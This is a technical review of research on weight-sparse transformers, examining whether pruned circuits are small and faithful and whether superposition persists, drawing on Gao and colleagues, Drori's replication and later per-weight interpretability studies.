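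A short post by a member of the group, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, argues that weight sparsity is a simple way to ensure that interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights. The post acknowledges that sparse weights imply sparse connections between features only if the neurons and channels are the features. If features are combinations of neurons, connections between them can interfere even when most weights are zero, as they did in the pair code. The argument cannot establish that superposition is gone, because it relies on each neuron and channel already standing for one feature.

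### What the constraint leaves free

Gao and colleagues limit what each attention or MLP block reads and writes with a function called AbsTopK, which keeps only the largest values by absolute size, usually a quarter of them. They apply it to the channels a block reads, to queries, keys and values, to MLP neurons, and to each block's output. At that setting, a block in a model with 2,048 residual-stream channels can write to at most 512 of them. The method does not directly limit how many channels are nonzero in the stream itself. The stream adds the blocks' outputs together, so four blocks that wrote to different channels could fill it.

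A weak pattern can therefore stay in the stream even if the next layer ignores it. RMSNorm rescales all the channels together before each read, which doesn't change which are largest, so the pattern has to be among the strongest quarter to get through. A later layer could strengthen it by writing to the same channels. Superposition could persist this way, as the LayerNorm allowed in Softmax Linear Units, though AbsTopK makes this harder.

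The two-layer replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, applied mild activation sparsity of 25 per cent to the residual stream as well, and the loss improved slightly. If the models had depended heavily on features hidden in weak channels, the loss should have risen. This is mildly reassuring, but the test was small. The models learned from simple stories, the widest still had about 1,000 channels available at a time, and the replication reports no comparison with a dense model under the same restriction.

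A limit of one active value in four leaves plenty of room for superposition elsewhere too. If 512 of 2,048 channels are active, they could hold 256 features at once, each on its own pair of channels, and different inputs could use overlapping pairs. To test whether a stricter limit would help, Gao and colleagues varied activation sparsity while keeping the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights constant. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between pretraining loss and the size of the circuits that performed simple tasks, but too much made it worse.

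They do not establish why. A strict limit may force a model to discard information or to put more into each active neuron, and circuit size cannot distinguish these explanations. The group does report that weight sparsity lets more neurons be active at once before features become polysemantic. Weight sparsity also makes activations sparser as a side effect. As the group removed more weights, the activations' kurtosis rose, meaning that more of their variation came from a few extreme values.

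The largest exemption is the dense table of token pairs, whose entries the model adds to its final scores. This table improved the loss. With a vocabulary of 2,048, the table has about 4.2 million entries, roughly ten times the number of nonzero weights in the 400,000-weight model described above.

The separate table for token pairs may also account for some of the reduction in interference that one might attribute to sparse weights. In Anthropic's tiny dense model, the harmful connection from "IN" to "utions" ran through a 256-dimensional stream, whereas a separate table could store such pairs without compressing them. A fair test of whether superposition has only moved would therefore have to give the dense baseline the same table.

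Gao and colleagues also try to leave every neuron and attention channel with at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons go dead (stop contributing to the model). In a model of width 2,048 with 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, MLP neurons already average four, so this rule would leave little freedom to give some neurons more connections than others. The rule made the loss worse, and its effect on interpretability was unclear. They say they might not use it again, because they suspect that it keeps some irrelevant neurons alive, which could make a random sample of neurons look less monosemantic.

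The rule worsens performance, which fits the view that weights are scarcer than neurons. Many neurons also still go dead, which would be surprising if the model were short of them. However, the group attributes the dead neurons to its optimisation procedure, so they may only show that training fails to find a use for them.

Training on more tokens did not improve the trade-off either. It lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. The models may have learned more complicated ways of doing the same tasks, or they may have packed more features into the same number of weights, which would mean that superposition grows during training.

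## How small are the circuits, and do they describe what the model does?

Gao and colleagues judge how interpretable a model is mainly by the size of its circuits. A circuit is a set of nodes and edges that carries out one behaviour. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. One neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. Spreading a feature over several neurons or channels takes more nodes and edges, so small circuits are indirect evidence that features are not spread out. That inference depends on whether the circuits describe what the whole model does.

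### Finding a circuit by switching nodes off

The group wrote 20 tasks by hand, each a choice between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=". In a third, it has to decide from a file's name whether to open the file for reading or writing.

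For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that still performs it. Every node gets a mask, which is a learned number between −1 and 1. While the mask is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the algorithm holds the node at its average activation over the pretraining text, which is called mean ablation. One set of masks applies to every prompt and every token position, and the model's own weights do not change. The algorithm adjusts the masks to minimise

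task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump with no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

The alternative to mean ablation is zero ablation, which sets the node to zero. The difference matters when a node's activation hardly varies. If a neuron's activation is always about 5, later layers may rely on that 5 as a constant. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation around it, while zero ablation removes both.

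After training the masks, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 86 per cent. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's final scores, which are often badly calibrated, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Rescaling can make a weak circuit look capable. Suppose a circuit scores the right answer only 0.2 higher than the wrong one on every prompt. The right answer then has a probability of 55 per cent, and the loss is about 0.60. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the gap to 2 and the probability to 88 per cent, which lowers the loss to 0.13 and meets the target.

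The search takes a lot of computation because the researchers ran pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good settings. It finds much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. It still leaves in some nodes that hardly matter, and the researchers removed these by hand from the circuits they studied closely.

Gao and colleagues tested whether sparse weights lead to smaller circuits by pruning a weight-sparse model and a dense model, with about the same pretraining loss, to a range of target losses. They measured circuit size mainly by the number of edges and averaged it across tasks with a geometric mean, so that one very large circuit would not dominate. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

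Comparing circuits by their number of edges somewhat favours the sparse model, whether or not it has less superposition. If a dense circuit keeps ten channels and ten neurons that read from them, there are 100 edges between them, because every weight is nonzero. In a sparse model whose neurons have four nonzero incoming weights each, the same number of nodes can have at most 40 edges.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrote one of GPT-2's weight matrices as the product of two matrices, which puts new units between the input and the output. They then looked for circuits among these units. Two versions with dense factors reproduced the original matrix exactly. A version with sparse factors only approximated it, but its circuits needed fewer edges for the same task performance. The number of edges therefore depends partly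 on how one writes a computation, and a smaller number does not by itself show that features overlap less.

### The circuit that closes a string

The group read three circuits by hand and spent roughly one researcher-day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps.

The first step happens in the earliest MLP, at the token that opens the string, which is an opening parenthesis followed by a double or single quotation mark. One neuron is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects quotes. A second neuron is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one, so it records the type. The MLP writes these two results to separate channels of the residual stream.

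The second step happens in an attention head in layer 10, at the last token before the string closes. The head's key comes from the quote detector and its value from the quote type. Its query is a constant positive number, so the head attends most to the token with the largest key, which is the opening quote, and copies the quote type from there to the last token. A positive result favours a closing double quote, and a negative one favours a single quote.

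As an invented example, suppose the product of query and key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The softmax then gives the opening quote a weight of about 0.98. If the value is 1 at a double opening quote, −1 at a single one, and 0 at all other tokens, the head outputs about 0.98 for a double quote and −0.98 for a single one. The other nodes in the circuit are the reads and writes that connect these parts.

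Gao and colleagues checked that the query is close to constant. Fixing it at one value across all the pretraining text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. A constant therefore reproduces most of what the query does, even outside the task.

The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons, query-key channel and value channel to the rest of the network. The group is optimistic that one could understand this circuit by following its edges, without examples of the task. The other 32 edges matter for superposition because they could give a node further meanings that never appear when a string is about to close. On the full pretraining text, some but not all of the circuit's nodes have exactly one meaning.

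### Counting brackets

Another circuit closes a list with "]]" if the list is nested inside another, and with "]" otherwise. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. A head in layer 2 reads these channels and, because its queries are almost zero, gives every token the same weight. It therefore computes the average number of opening brackets per token, which it writes to a single channel whose strength represents the nesting depth. A head in layer 4 signals a nested list only when this depth exceeds a threshold set by the head's attention sink.

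Averaging is an unreliable way to count, so Gao and colleagues could use the circuit to predict two ways to fool the model, and both worked. For example, one opening bracket among 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 would tell a flat list from a nested one. But two brackets among 40 tokens also give 0.05, so a long nested list should look flat. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the list look nested.

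This is better evidence than a low task loss because the predictions concerned inputs unlike those used for pruning, and the full model, with all its nodes working, made the predicted errors on long lists. Those errors also varied with the strength of the depth channel, as they should if the explanation is right. However, dense models of similar capability also made errors on long lists, so part of the effect may be a weakness that small models share.

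In its simplest form, this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but 283 edges connect its six channels to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task.

The researchers left out these parts because they seemed redundant. To check one of them, they replaced what layer 3 adds to the depth channel with a linear function of what layer 2 adds. This raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed layer 3's contribution. Most of that contribution therefore repeats layer 2, but about a sixth of its effect is unexplained.

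The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type. Later, a second head looks up that token by the name and copies the type to the end of the text. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges in total. The group says this circuit may also be difficult to understand without task data.

### Pruning for a nonsense task

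The two-layer replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026), is also a critique of the pruning method. Drori trained three weight-sparse models and one dense model on 2 billion tokens, then pruned them on three tasks in English. In the first task, the model has to continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". In the second, the sentence includes two people, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person mentioned. In the third, the model has to choose between a full stop and a question mark.

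The main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at a given loss. On the third task, only two did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so the advantage of sparse models does not come only from having fewer edges between the same nodes. The comparison is rough, however, because his models did not all have the same number of nonzero weights.

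Unlike Gao and colleagues, Drori used zero ablation, because it usually gave much smaller circuits. One commenter on his post was surprised because they had generally found the opposite. Drori later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". His criticisms therefore apply most directly to circuits found with zero ablation, and he did not test the circuits that Gao and colleagues published.

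His most striking test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, so "when leo went to the woods" should continue with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95 per cent for the right word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more, but there was no reason for the model to have learned it.

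Pruning can do this because there are so many sets of nodes to choose from. A model with only 1,000 nodes has more than 10⁵⁷ possible sets of 30. The weights are fixed, but choosing which nodes to remove is a form of training, and it can assemble a new computation from parts that the model uses for other things. Drori cites earlier work in which similar masks made networks with random weights perform well on image tasks.

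Pruning also changed how the model solved real tasks. When the full model chooses between "he" and "she", one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the person's name. In the pruned circuit for this task, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still gives the right answer because its remaining value channels are strongly active on names and very weak elsewhere, so averaging over all the tokens mostly picks up the name. But it leaves out the step by which the full model finds the name.

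Some nodes had different meanings in the pruned and full models. In the circuit for "him" and "her", one node was negative on female names after pruning but positive on male names in the full model. Another node in that task indicated the gender of the first person mentioned when the pruned model reached the end of the text, but its activation at that point did not depend on the first person in the full model. A node in a third circuit recognised questions in the pruned model but not in the full model.

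Pruning can hide superposition by removing interference along with the nodes that cause it. Suppose a neuron responds both to female names and to questions. If pruning switches off the nodes through which questions reach it, the neuron will seem to have only one meaning. To find out whether a node is monosemantic, researchers therefore have to look at its activations in the full model, on varied text.

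### Circuits that follow the wrong rule

Drori also tested whether circuits behave like the full model on new inputs. For the task with "him" and "her", he pruned only on sentences about two people of opposite genders, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Matching the first person's gender gives the right pronoun in these sentences, and so does choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

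He ran pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender, so they followed the second rule. The full model was right on 81 per cent of these sentences and 89 per cent of those with opposite genders, so it must have been using something closer to the first rule.

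Both rules gave the same answers on the pruning data, so it is not surprising that some circuits followed the wrong one. Pruning rewards a circuit for giving the right answers, whether or not it gets them the way the full model does. Including sentences with two people of the same gender would have ruled out the second rule, but a researcher who doesn't already know which rules are possible can't always choose such examples.

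Normalisation may cause part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales it up by a larger factor than in the full model. If a circuit keeps only a few of the nodes that favour the right answer, their small contribution can become large enough to decide the result. When Drori held the scaling at the values from the full model, he needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. These circuits did better on sentences with two people of the same gender in the 3,072-channel model but worse in the 1,024-channel model. He warns that he tuned the settings only once for each model and task, so some of the difference may be luck.

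Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and says his results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training itself is promising. A model could have well-separated features even if pruning finds the wrong circuit in it. But the size of the pruned circuits is the main evidence that weight-sparse training separates features, so a flaw in pruning weakens that evidence.

### Deleting the circuit

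Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They ablated only the circuit's nodes, left the rest of the model intact, and found that performance on the task collapsed. The circuits therefore cannot consist of parts the model hardly uses. Drori's nonsense circuit could not pass an equivalent test, because the full model does not perform the nonsense task.

A circuit can pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity and still omit important nodes. Suppose three nodes add 2, 3 and −3 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 2. Keeping only the first node gives 2, so it seems sufficient. Deleting only the first gives 0, so it also seems necessary. Yet deleting only the second gives −1, and the model gets the answer wrong. The second and third nodes both matter, but the tests don't detect this if they always remove the two together, because their contributions cancel.

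Drori looked for omissions of this kind. He ranked all nodes by how much the task loss rose when he ablated each one, and checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined left out many of them. He did not consider this conclusive, because many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. He suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range, much as a constant bias would.

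Yan and colleagues report a less favourable result from deleting circuits. They trained their own weight-sparse model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and measured how much deleting a circuit lowered the score of correct answers relative to wrong ones. On a task about comparing numbers and one about pronouns, the effect was similar to what they found with their own method. On two others, completing a Python function's documentation and identifying who is being given something, deleting the circuit barely reduced this relative score or even raised it.

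Yan and colleagues used a very different model from those of Gao and colleagues, so their result does not refute Gao and colleagues' test. They turned activation sparsity off, and about a third of their model's weights were nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. They also chose nodes by estimating each one's effect from gradients, which Gao and colleagues had found much less effective than learning masks. Still, the result shows that weight sparsity alone does not guarantee circuits that pass a deletion test.

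### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet causal scrubbing, a stricter standard that Lawrence Chan and others proposed in 2022. Under this standard, if an explanation treats two activations of a node as meaning the same thing, exchanging them must not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's activation with any value it takes on the pretraining text must not affect performance either.

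For example, suppose an explanation describes a node as on inside double-quoted strings and off elsewhere. If the node's activation is 0.9 in one such string and 1.4 in another, the first condition requires that swapping these values changes nothing. The group tested something similar by allowing each node only two values, low and high. This worked for many tasks, but not all. One node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels: one for text outside a list, one for a flat list and one for a nested list. The results were noisy, but among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights generally tolerated two-valued nodes better. Their circuits were also larger, so smaller circuits are not always simpler in other respects.

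In early experiments, the group found the second condition much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Mean ablation replaces each irrelevant node with a single typical value, while causal scrubbing requires the circuit to keep working across all the values the node normally takes. Gao and colleagues argue that the weaker test is acceptable because unusual combinations of average activations should harm performance far more often than they help. They therefore expect mean ablation to be more likely to make a circuit look too large than too small.

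That argument is weaker when an algorithm chooses which nodes to ablate. Even if most combinations are harmful, the algorithm searches for the rare ones that help. Drori's nonsense task shows that such combinations exist, at least for zero ablation.

Gao and colleagues prefer mean ablation to activation patching, another common method. Patching replaces a node's activation with its activation on a second, closely matched prompt. If both prompts use the same variable name, patching leaves the name unchanged, so it may miss the nodes that carry the name. In early experiments, they found that patching made good scores easier to get but led to less satisfying circuits.

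### Random and adversarial ablation

A commenter on Drori's post proposed a test to expose nodes that cancel each other. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an adversary then chooses which of the others to ablate so as to make the loss as high as possible. In the example with contributions of 2, 3 and −3, the adversary would ablate the second node and leave the third on, so a circuit containing only the first node would fail. A less demanding version ablates random subsets of the other nodes.

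The adversary needs limits, since it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in a particular input. The commenter's team requires it to use one set of ablations for a whole batch of text. They suggest this would also remove the need to hold the normalisation at its original values.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use adversarial ablation to split an ordinary model's weights into simpler parts. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For every input, a second network estimates which parts matter. They train the parts so that, as far as possible, an adversary can switch off the others, completely or partly and in any combination, without changing the output much. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can also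 separate operations on features in superposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a dense language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, so their results do not show how large a weight-sparse model's circuits would be under the same requirement. Drori considers the natural next step to be finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

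### Small circuits without sparse weights

Small circuits are weaker evidence for weight sparsity in particular if other models also have them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 can be active at a time. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 MLP neurons preserved 95 per cent of that probability, while deleting those 11 left 20 per cent of it. For 14 of 15 further prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons preserved at least 95 per cent, with a median size of 12.

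These circuits explain less than those of Gao and colleagues. Each covers one prompt rather than a whole task, and Korznikov and colleagues counted only MLP neurons. They also used zero ablation, so Drori's concerns may apply to their circuits too.

Ordinary dense models may be a greater challenge. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. In their main test, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked ones and mean-ablated the rest. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and deleting them removed almost all of that preference.

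Circuits built from MLP neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP output channels. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the neurons, unlike the output channels, form a privileged basis.

The 16-fold result is harder to interpret because the nodes that Gao and colleagues prune include reads and writes of residual channels. Weight-sparse training encourages features to line up with these channels, so some of the difference could come from better alignment rather than less overlap. A comparison that allowed the dense model's residual stream to be rotated before pruning would help separate these two explanations.

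These results do not show that the dense model is as easy to read as the sparse one. Arora and colleagues prune only the MLP neurons in these circuits and leave attention intact. They also treat the same neuron at different token positions as separate nodes, while Gao and colleagues apply each mask at every position. The tasks, models and units of measurement all differ, so the two sets of circuit sizes cannot be compared directly.

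It is also unclear whether the neuron circuits are faithful. The commenter who proposed adversarial ablation suspected that recent work on neurons has the same problem with cancellation, but had not checked. Arora and colleagues do not train masks to minimise the loss, which leaves less room for assembling an artificial circuit. They also changed neurons in the full model. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", scaling the activation of a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

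The largest remaining difference may be in the number of connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges between the thousand highest-ranked neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to recover just over 80 per cent of the model's preference for the right verb. They acknowledge that, even before counting edges, a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The sparse circuit that closes strings has 9 edges, few enough to draw them all.

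## Does superposition persist in the weights that survive?

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their weight-sparse models still spread concepts over shared nodes in harder tasks, and they do not claim that the models are free of superposition. They don't count how many nodes have more than one meaning.

Even the circuit that closes strings, one of the cleanest that Gao and colleagues found, is mixed. Its best node is the channel that the layer-10 attention head writes to. Across the whole pretraining text, this channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked it as a good example. When they sampled residual-channel reads at random, after discarding dead ones, they found them "somewhat interpretable". They point out that models this small are unlikely to represent very complex concepts. A node with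 no obvious meaning is therefore less likely to stand for something too subtle to recognise, and more likely to mix several things.

### Two explanations for the remaining overlap

Gao and colleagues' two suggested reasons are that a little superposition may be useful in itself and that the models may be too narrow.

Superposition can save weights when features have effects in common, even though sharing neurons in the six-neuron pair code used more weights than keeping features apart. As an invented example, suppose that four nodes each raise the scores of two tokens, with no token in common. This takes 8 read weights. Six features can each use a different pair of these nodes, which takes 12 write weights. Each feature then raises the scores of four tokens, and the total is 20 weights. If each feature had its own node, it would need one write weight and four read weights, for a total of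 30 across the six features. The shared arrangement is in superposition, since it represents six features in four dimensions, and here it uses fewer weights.

Whether the example contains superposition depends on what one counts as a feature. If one says that the model has only four features, one per node, and that the other six are combinations of them, nothing is in superposition. Four features is the more natural description if each node's two tokens have something obvious in common, such as being closing brackets. A researcher who starts from the six would call the same nodes polysemantic.

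Widening the models while keeping the same number of nonzero weights could distinguish the two explanations. The overlap should fade if it occurs because the models are too narrow, but some should remain if it occurs because sharing saves weights.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) offers some evidence that a narrow layer shares its neurons. It compares the neurons of a teacher MLP with those of student MLPs. In a narrow student with 2,560 neurons, 9 per cent of the teacher's neurons had a close match in the student's weights. Another 7 per cent had no match but counted as represented in the student's activations, which suggests that several student neurons represent them together. But the criterion for "represented" is weak, because the student's neurons could predict a median of 62 per cent of the variance in the unmatched but represented neurons, compared with 53 per cent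 in teacher neurons that counted as neither matched nor represented.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate an 8,192-neuron layer of their sparse-activation model. The small MLP reproduced the layer's output with a normalised squared error of 0.078, so an eighth as many neurons could reproduce most of the output. Features sharing neurons would explain this, but the small MLP could also have reached a low error by copying only the features that matter most.

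### How merging nodes can hide superposition

Merging nodes that look redundant could hide some superposition in the published circuits, as Gao and colleagues warn. An invented example shows how. Two nodes, X and Y, hold three features. One feature adds 1 to X, another adds 1 to Y, and a third adds 1 to both. A later neuron detects the third feature by computing

ReLU(X + Y − 1)

which gives 1 when that feature is on and 0 when only one of the others is.

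Suppose that only the third feature occurs in the task. X and Y then always have the same value, so Y looks redundant. A researcher could delete Y, double X, and see no change in the task loss. On other text, however, the neuron would compute ReLU(2X − 1), which also gives 1 when only the feature that uses X is on. The simplified circuit appears to have one node with one meaning, but the model needed two nodes to keep three features apart.

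To guard against this, Gao and colleagues tested their merges on the pretraining text as well as on the task. In the circuit that counts brackets, attention layers 2 and 3 both write to the channel for nesting depth. The two layers' outputs were highly correlated, so a linear copy of layer 2's contribution could replace most of layer 3's. One layer's output would not predict the other's if the layers held different features in combination, which they call cross-layer superposition. They also found that one head in layer 3 does essentially the same computation as layer 2, while another copies layer 2's result. They conclude that cross-layer superposition is unlikely here.

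The same circuit originally included a final MLP that reads the signal for a nested list. Removing that MLP's output raised the pretraining loss by 0.000269, and a linear replacement raised it by 0.000058.

These checks support the merges, but the linear replacement leaves about a fifth of the final MLP's effect unexplained, and a similar share of layer 3's. The remainder could come from a slight curve in the relationship between the two signals or from a weaker feature that uses the same channel. For layer 3, the remaining increase in loss is 0.0007, almost five times the increase from setting the string-closing head's query to zero in another model.

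### Turning nodes into switches

In their test of two-valued nodes, Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation x as follows:

ψ(x) = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

With ℓ = 0 and r = 2, for example, activations of 0.3 and 0.9 both become 0, while 1.2 and 5 both become 2. To choose starting values for ℓ and r, the algorithm tries splitting each node's range at one quarter, one half and three quarters, takes the average activation on each side, and keeps the split that harms performance least. It then gradually turns each node into a hard switch between the two values. If the task loss hardly rises, the circuit needs only a low or high value from each node.

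Models with more total parameters but the same number of nonzero weights were generally less affected by this change. Reducing the number of nonzero weights made models more sensitive to it, although it also made their circuits smaller.

This could mean that limiting the number of weights leads a model to encode more information in the strength of its activations, since doing so uses fewer weights. One channel with three levels needs one weight to write it and one to read it, while two on-or-off channels need two of each.

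The size of the circuits could also explain the result. Gao and colleagues pruned every circuit to the same task loss before they limited each node's activation to two values. A sparser model's circuit has fewer nodes, so each one probably contributes more to the task, and rounding its activation does more harm. Nodes in a larger circuit may partly duplicate one another, so errors in some of them matter less.

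### Have features moved into activation strengths?

A node can fail the switch test even if it holds only one feature. The three-level node for nesting depth is one example. The group also found attention keys that grow steadily through the text, which makes the head attend more to recent tokens. In each case, the strength of the activation measures a single quantity, but the test cannot distinguish this from superposition.

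The sign of an activation can also separate features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a visualiser for Gao and colleagues' model on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the parts of language models. Lin and colleagues label positive and negative activations separately because both carry meaning. For example, one MLP neuron has its strongest positive activations on the Python keyword "for" and its strongest negative activations on the function "sorted".

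This resembles the toy model that stored two features as opposite directions in one dimension. That scheme failed only when both features were present, and a single token can't be both "for" and "sorted", so the neuron could represent both without that problem. But its GeLU function maps negative inputs to between about −0.17 and 0, so later layers would receive at most a faint signal for "sorted". Residual channels have no such limit, so they can represent opposite pairs more easily. Lin and colleagues warn that their work on this model is not yet fully validated, and one neuron does not show how common such pairs are.

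### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested weights one at a time on varied text. They sampled nonzero MLP weights from two weight-sparse models and two dense ones. The sparse models are Gao and colleagues' Python model, in which about 99 per cent of weights are zero, and Drori's model from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, in which about 98 per cent are. The dense models are Drori's dense model, which has the same architecture as his sparse one, and Pythia-70m, a small general-purpose language model.

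They set each weight to zero, one at a time, and measure how much the model's prediction changes at every token. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They take the positions that account for the top 90 per cent of the total change and show them to a language model, with eight tokens of context on each side. The language model writes a predicate, a short Python function that should return "true" wherever the weight matters. It makes 100 attempts, and the best one becomes the weight's explanation.

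To score a predicate f, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compare the losses of four versions of the model. CE₀ is the loss of the intact model, and CE∅ is its loss without the weight. The difference between them, ΔCE, is the effect of removing the weight. CE_f is the loss when the weight works only where f is true, and CE_¬f is the loss when it works only where f is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/ΔCE

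inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀)/ΔCE

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

A good predicate has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, because the weight is needed only where the predicate is true. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404. If restoring it only where f is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.75. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3403, inverse is 0.25. The score is 0.75, which is just enough to count as interpretable.

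The predicate must also be true at no more than half of all positions. Otherwise, a function that always returned "true" would get a perfect score. This limit matters because recovery and inverse measure nearly the same thing. If removing the weight at one token affected only the prediction at that token, the two scores would add up to exactly 1. Attention can carry effects to later tokens, but the published examples still come very close, with pairs such as 0.27 and 0.73 or 0.34 and 0.65. Inverse therefore does little to catch predicates that are too broad. A predicate could be true at many positions where the weight does nothing and still score well, as long as it stayed within the limit.

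The limit does keep a predicate from succeeding by chance. A predicate that is true at a random fraction of positions recovers about that fraction of the effect, so under the limit it would score at most about 0.5.

One weight in layer 6 of the Python model passes easily. Its predicate is true at the tokens "import" and "from", which begin Python's import statements. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.00042, and restoring it only at those two tokens reverses the whole increase.

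### How many weights pass

Because a predicate may fit quirks of the text that produced it, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also score it on text that the language model has not seen. Their strictest measure, the robust rate, uses ten separate held-out samples. A weight passes only if its average score is at least 0.75 and clearly higher than noise could produce. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that pass each version of the test.

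| Model | Same text | One held-out sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The study's ICML conference listing, titled *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which are the rates for one held-out sample. The abstract's range may come from another run or other settings, since the choice of language model alone changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points. The order of the four models stayed the same with every language model tested.

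The robust rates are best for comparing models, because scores in dense models depend more on the choice of text. Stable differences between weights accounted for about 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores in the sparse models, but only 47 per cent in Pythia-70m. For the two models trained on stories, the sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's on one held-out sample, but more than six times as high on the robust measure.

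Although a larger share of the sparse model's nonzero weights pass the robust test, fewer weights pass in total. In the dense story model, about 15 of every 1,000 weights pass. In the sparse model, only about 20 of every 1,000 are nonzero, and about 2 of those pass. Weight sparsity therefore reduces the number of unexplained weights per 1,000 from about 985 to about 18, mostly by removing them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zero weights as trivially interpretable, so they say that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have explanations. But a zero weight can't carry superposition, so the relevant figure here is the share of nonzero weights that pass.

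The comparison also doesn't show that superposition is lower at equal capability. The two story models have the same architecture but may not have the same loss, because limiting the weights usually makes the loss worse.

### A neuron with nine input weights

One neuron in the Python model is active mainly on numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, each reading one channel of the residual stream. The method finds a separate predicate for each weight, and most of these concern the length of a number. Some weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two- or three-digit numbers, and others for numbers in general or for other tokens.

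Each weight therefore has a narrower function than the neuron. Removing a weight for three-digit numbers should change the model's predictions after "200" but not after "7". Someone looking only at the neuron's activation would see a general digit detector, because the neuron adds its nine inputs into a single number.

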